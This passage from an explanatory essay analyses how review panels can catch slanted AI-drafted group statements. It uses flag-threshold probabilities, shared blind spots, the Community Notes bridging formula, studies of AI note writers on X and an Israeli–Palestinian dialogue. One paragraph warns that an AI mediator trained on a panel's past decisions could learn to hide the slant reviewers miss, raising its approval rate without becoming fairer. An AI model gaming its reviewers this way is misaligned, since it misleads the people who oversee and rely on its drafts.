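Here C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of seven, and *r* is 0.4 for a slanted draft and 0.05 for a fair one.

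The chance that all seven participants miss a slanted draft is 0.6<sup>7</sup>, or 2.8%, so acting on any single flag catches 97% of slanted drafts. But the chance that nobody flags a fair draft is 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or 70%, so the same rule stops 30% of fair drafts. Requiring at least two flags lets through the drafts that get exactly one. These are 7 × 0.4 × 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or 13%, of slanted drafts, so the stricter rule catches 84%. They are 7 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or 26%, of fair drafts, so it stops 4%.

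The last two columns show the average result for 100 drafts, of which 10 are slanted.

| Rule | Slanted drafts stopped | Fair drafts stopped | Slanted drafts that reach the group | Number of fair drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 40% | 5% | 6 | 4.5 |
| Panel, any one flag | 97% | 30% | 0.3 | 27 |
| Panel, two flags | 84% | 4% | 1.6 | 4 |
| Panel, three flags | 58% | 0.4% | 4.2 | 0.3 |
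| Panel, four flags | 29% | 0.02% | 7.1 | 0.02 |

Requiring two flags works better than a single reviewer on both measures, but requiring four, a simple majority, catches fewer slanted drafts than one reviewer would. This is consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority vote of independent voters is more accurate than a single voter only if each voter is right more than half the time. These reviewers miss most slanted drafts, so requiring a majority makes the panel miss even more.

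The best threshold also depends on what a flag does. If a flag only starts a discussion, stopping 30% of fair drafts does little harm beyond the time it takes. Organisers could let one or two flags start the discussion, then require a majority vote to reject the draft once members have heard the evidence.

If members have divided the reading, one flag that names a missing paragraph should be enough to start a discussion, since the others can check it in seconds. Only two members have read the carer's paragraph. If each independently has a 40% chance of noticing that a draft ignores it, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, but only a 16% chance that both do.

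### When members share a blind spot

All these figures hold only if the members make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all seven notice the same 40% of slanted drafts. Each slanted draft then gets either seven flags or none, so the panel catches 40% whatever the threshold, no better than one person.

Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the slanted drafts have a fault that nobody on the panel can see, and each member catches 80% of the rest. Each member still catches 40% of the slanted drafts overall, but the panel can't catch more than 50% under any rule, even if it adds more people of the same kind.

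Organisers can test whether reviewers share a blind spot by planting slanted drafts. If seven reviewers each missed 60% of these drafts independently, all seven would miss about one draft in 36. If all seven missed the same 12 of 20 planted drafts, they would share a blind spot.

Shared politics is a likely cause. In the 2023 writing-assistant experiment, people noticed slant 10% of the time when they agreed with it and 30% of the time when they disagreed. At those rates, under a two-flag rule, a panel of seven members who all agreed with a draft's slant would catch it 15% of the time. A panel of four who agreed and three who disagreed would catch it 39% of the time. Seven who disagreed would catch it 67% of the time, but organisers don't know in advance which way the drafts will lean.

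Giving members different tasks may also make their mistakes less alike. One could check the wording and another the order, while the rest look for omissions.

### Requiring agreement across opposing camps

A panel could go further and require agreement between people who normally disagree. Whether this helps depends on what they have to agree on.

If both camps must flag a draft before the panel stops it, slanted drafts get through more easily, because the camp that benefits from the slant rarely notices it. At the rates above, a panel of three supporters and three opponents would produce a flag from each camp only 18% of the time, compared with 35% for two flags from any of its members.

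If drafts instead need approval from both camps, a slanted one is harder to pass. But either camp can then block every draft, which gives extra power to the camp that prefers the status quo.

Community Notes is the largest working example of the approval rule. Volunteers on the social network X use it to add short, sourced notes to misleading posts. X began testing it in January 2021. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025.

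Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then estimates how much of the support comes from raters who share a viewpoint. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, give the model as

predicted rating = μ + *i*<sub>r</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>r</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>.

The baseline μ is how favourable ratings are in general, and *i*<sub>r</sub> is how generous this rater is. The algorithm infers the rater's viewpoint, *f*<sub>r</sub>, and the note's slant, *f*<sub>n</sub>, from patterns in the ratings. The remaining term, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. X shows the note publicly if this score is high enough.

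In a simplified example, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the baseline is 0.5, and raters are equally generous and have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. If 900 raters on one side find a note helpful and 100 on the other side don't, a slant of 0.5 explains every rating, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note's helpfulness score is zero, although 90% of raters liked it. A second note that 80% of each side finds helpful has no slant and scores 0.3, so it ranks higher despite less total support.

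### What happened when AI systems wrote the notes

In the earliest large comparison, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes earned public display between September 2025 and March 2026. The median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, a difference that could be chance. Most notes never got a verdict, including 71.5% of those by AI. Some lacked ratings, and others had support from only one side.

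In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), by contrast, X displayed 13% of the 1,614 notes from the study's AI writer and 18% of the human notes on the same posts. But AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of theirs before the AI note appeared, and the earlier notes received more ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Acceptance therefore partly reflects the order in which drafts reach raters, which could also affect a panel reviewing a long list.

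*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, X's own AI writer was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of all ratings. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the AI writer proposed its note first 60% of the time. The researchers work on Community Notes and are evaluating their own product, although X publishes the ratings and the algorithm.

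The efficiency comes partly from predicting how raters will respond. The developers trained the writer on what people had previously found helpful, and it discards drafts that seem unlikely to pass. It also deletes published proposals whose early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers' time, but an organiser should hesitate before copying it. An AI mediator trained on a panel's past decisions would learn to avoid slant that the panel notices but not slant that it misses, so its approval rate would rise even if its drafts became no fairer.

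When Li and Bakker's raters had criticisms, they called AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for human notes. AI notes also got better average ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, though this advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. The AI's characteristic fault was writing notes that raters called unnecessary (36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes), often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

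These ratings apply to one note at a time, so they can't show whether the writers correct one side's posts more than the other's. Few people now choose which posts to correct. According to an early Tow Center count in the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

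### How a group statement differs from a factual note

Raters can check a factual note against outside sources, but a group statement only against what members wrote. A resident can sincerely dislike a faithful draft that records her neighbours' objections and prefer one that omits them.

An approval rule that rewards agreement would favour the second draft, so a panel should judge only whether a draft represents the contributions fairly. Members who support the road charge can still agree that the baker opposes it.

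The Community Notes formula also needs data that a small panel lacks, because X infers viewpoints from long rating histories and seven residents who meet once have none. Organisers would have to ask the residents for their views and decide which disagreement matters. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that Community Notes raters divide over trust in institutions as well as politics. A high street panel balanced between drivers and cyclists could still consist entirely of people who trust the council.

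### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

A project among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders applied cross-camp review to group statements. From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. About 120 people then joined a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

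As in the 2023 policy process, participants wrote statements and voted on one another's, and software selected those with high bridging agreement. This time the software also used a version of the Community Notes formula. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series, instructed to keep participants' words and phrases, merged the selected statements into drafts.

Language experts compared the drafts with the original statements. The team then revised the drafts until a stakeholder group with representatives from all sides considered them fair. All participants could vote on every statement, and nobody used AI to estimate missing votes.

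The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. It also produced five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84% agreement. Participants ranked a ceasefire and the release of all hostages first among the demands.

A mixed group can notice that two sides might read a statement differently, which a reviewer from one side could easily miss. The Israeli dialogue had produced a statement that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 crossed a red line. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results, some worried that this would also forbid explaining why the attack happened. The group agreed that justifying the attack meant calling it morally right, while explaining it meant analysing its causes.

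The voting figures are weaker evidence that the review itself helped. Konya and colleagues don't report how many drafts the reviewers changed, and no group voted on unreviewed versions. The software had already picked statements likely to win agreement, and the participants had chosen to work for peace. The reviewers were representatives and experts, not a panel drawn by lot from the participants.

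The paper explains that reviews are joint because human experts can bring in their own bias. It also warns that selecting for agreement favours bland statements. The message with the least agreement, at 84%, was a demand to end occupation and settlement expansion, yet participants ranked it second of the five in importance. The message with the most agreement, at 96%, was a recognition of both peoples' right to self-determination, and it ranked fourth. A review panel that dropped the message with the least agreement would therefore have removed one that participants considered among the most important.

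### Time, capture and early access

Reading accounts for little of the time a panel review can take from participants. If seven of 50 residents read for seven minutes and talk for fifteen, they spend about two and a half hours in total, but the other 43 lose almost 16 hours if they sit and wait. Holding the review over lunch would avoid most of the waiting.

Confident members can dominate the discussion. With seven independent reviewers and a two-flag rule, 26% of slanted drafts get exactly two flags, and a persuasive member can get any of these through by talking one person out of a flag. To limit this, organisers could let members withdraw flags only in private and publish the count from before the discussion. Two members acting together can also flag every draft they dislike, which is a good reason for a flag to start a discussion rather than remove the draft by itself.

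The cross-camp rule in Community Notes doesn't fully prevent capture either. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that the most active raters are also the most polarised, and that a few of them can block or promote notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) shows in simulations that a coordinated group can suppress helpful notes with a particular lean. Drawing a new panel by lot for each round would make both problems less likely, because nobody could gain influence by turning up more often.

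Panel members also see the drafts before other participants do. They can prepare arguments, warn allies or grow attached to a text they helped correct. Ten minutes' notice at a meeting gives them little advantage, but a week's notice in an online process could matter. Organisers can shorten this notice and release the panel's reasons with the drafts.

### A small panel or editing rights for everyone

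If all fifty residents could edit the draft, none would have the privilege of seeing it early. The carer, who may not be on the panel, would also be included. If all fifty reviewed independently and flagged drafts at the same rates as before, a rule that stops any draft with at least eight flags would stop practically every slanted draft and only 0.3% of fair ones.

People may check less carefully when many others are checking too. If each person's catch rate fell from 40% to 10%, the same rule would catch only 12% of slanted drafts. Seven people who know that the group depends on them may take more care, although nobody has tested this for group statements.

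Evidence from X suggests that participation falls when a text keeps changing. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which its Grok model drafts and revises after contributors rate them and suggest changes. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts on average, so the feedback seems to have helped. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

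A shortage of raters probably explains much of this gap. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 23 for human notes. Only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, and 22% rated the fifth. Those who took part were more polarised than other raters, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves.

Contributors to Collaborative Notes can only suggest edits, and the system selects which to use. De and colleagues estimate that it adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. That suits fact-checking, but residents deliberating about a high street come in large part to contribute value judgments, so they would need the right to change the text themselves.

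It makes most sense for the whole group to edit the statement it is about to adopt. By then there are perhaps 126 words to check instead of 500, and everyone has a reason to read them. The Finnish members ran short of time even with about ten facts to edit, so organisers would need to set aside a proper session for the editing. A panel is better suited to the earlier drafts, provided the whole group can restore anything the panel rejects.
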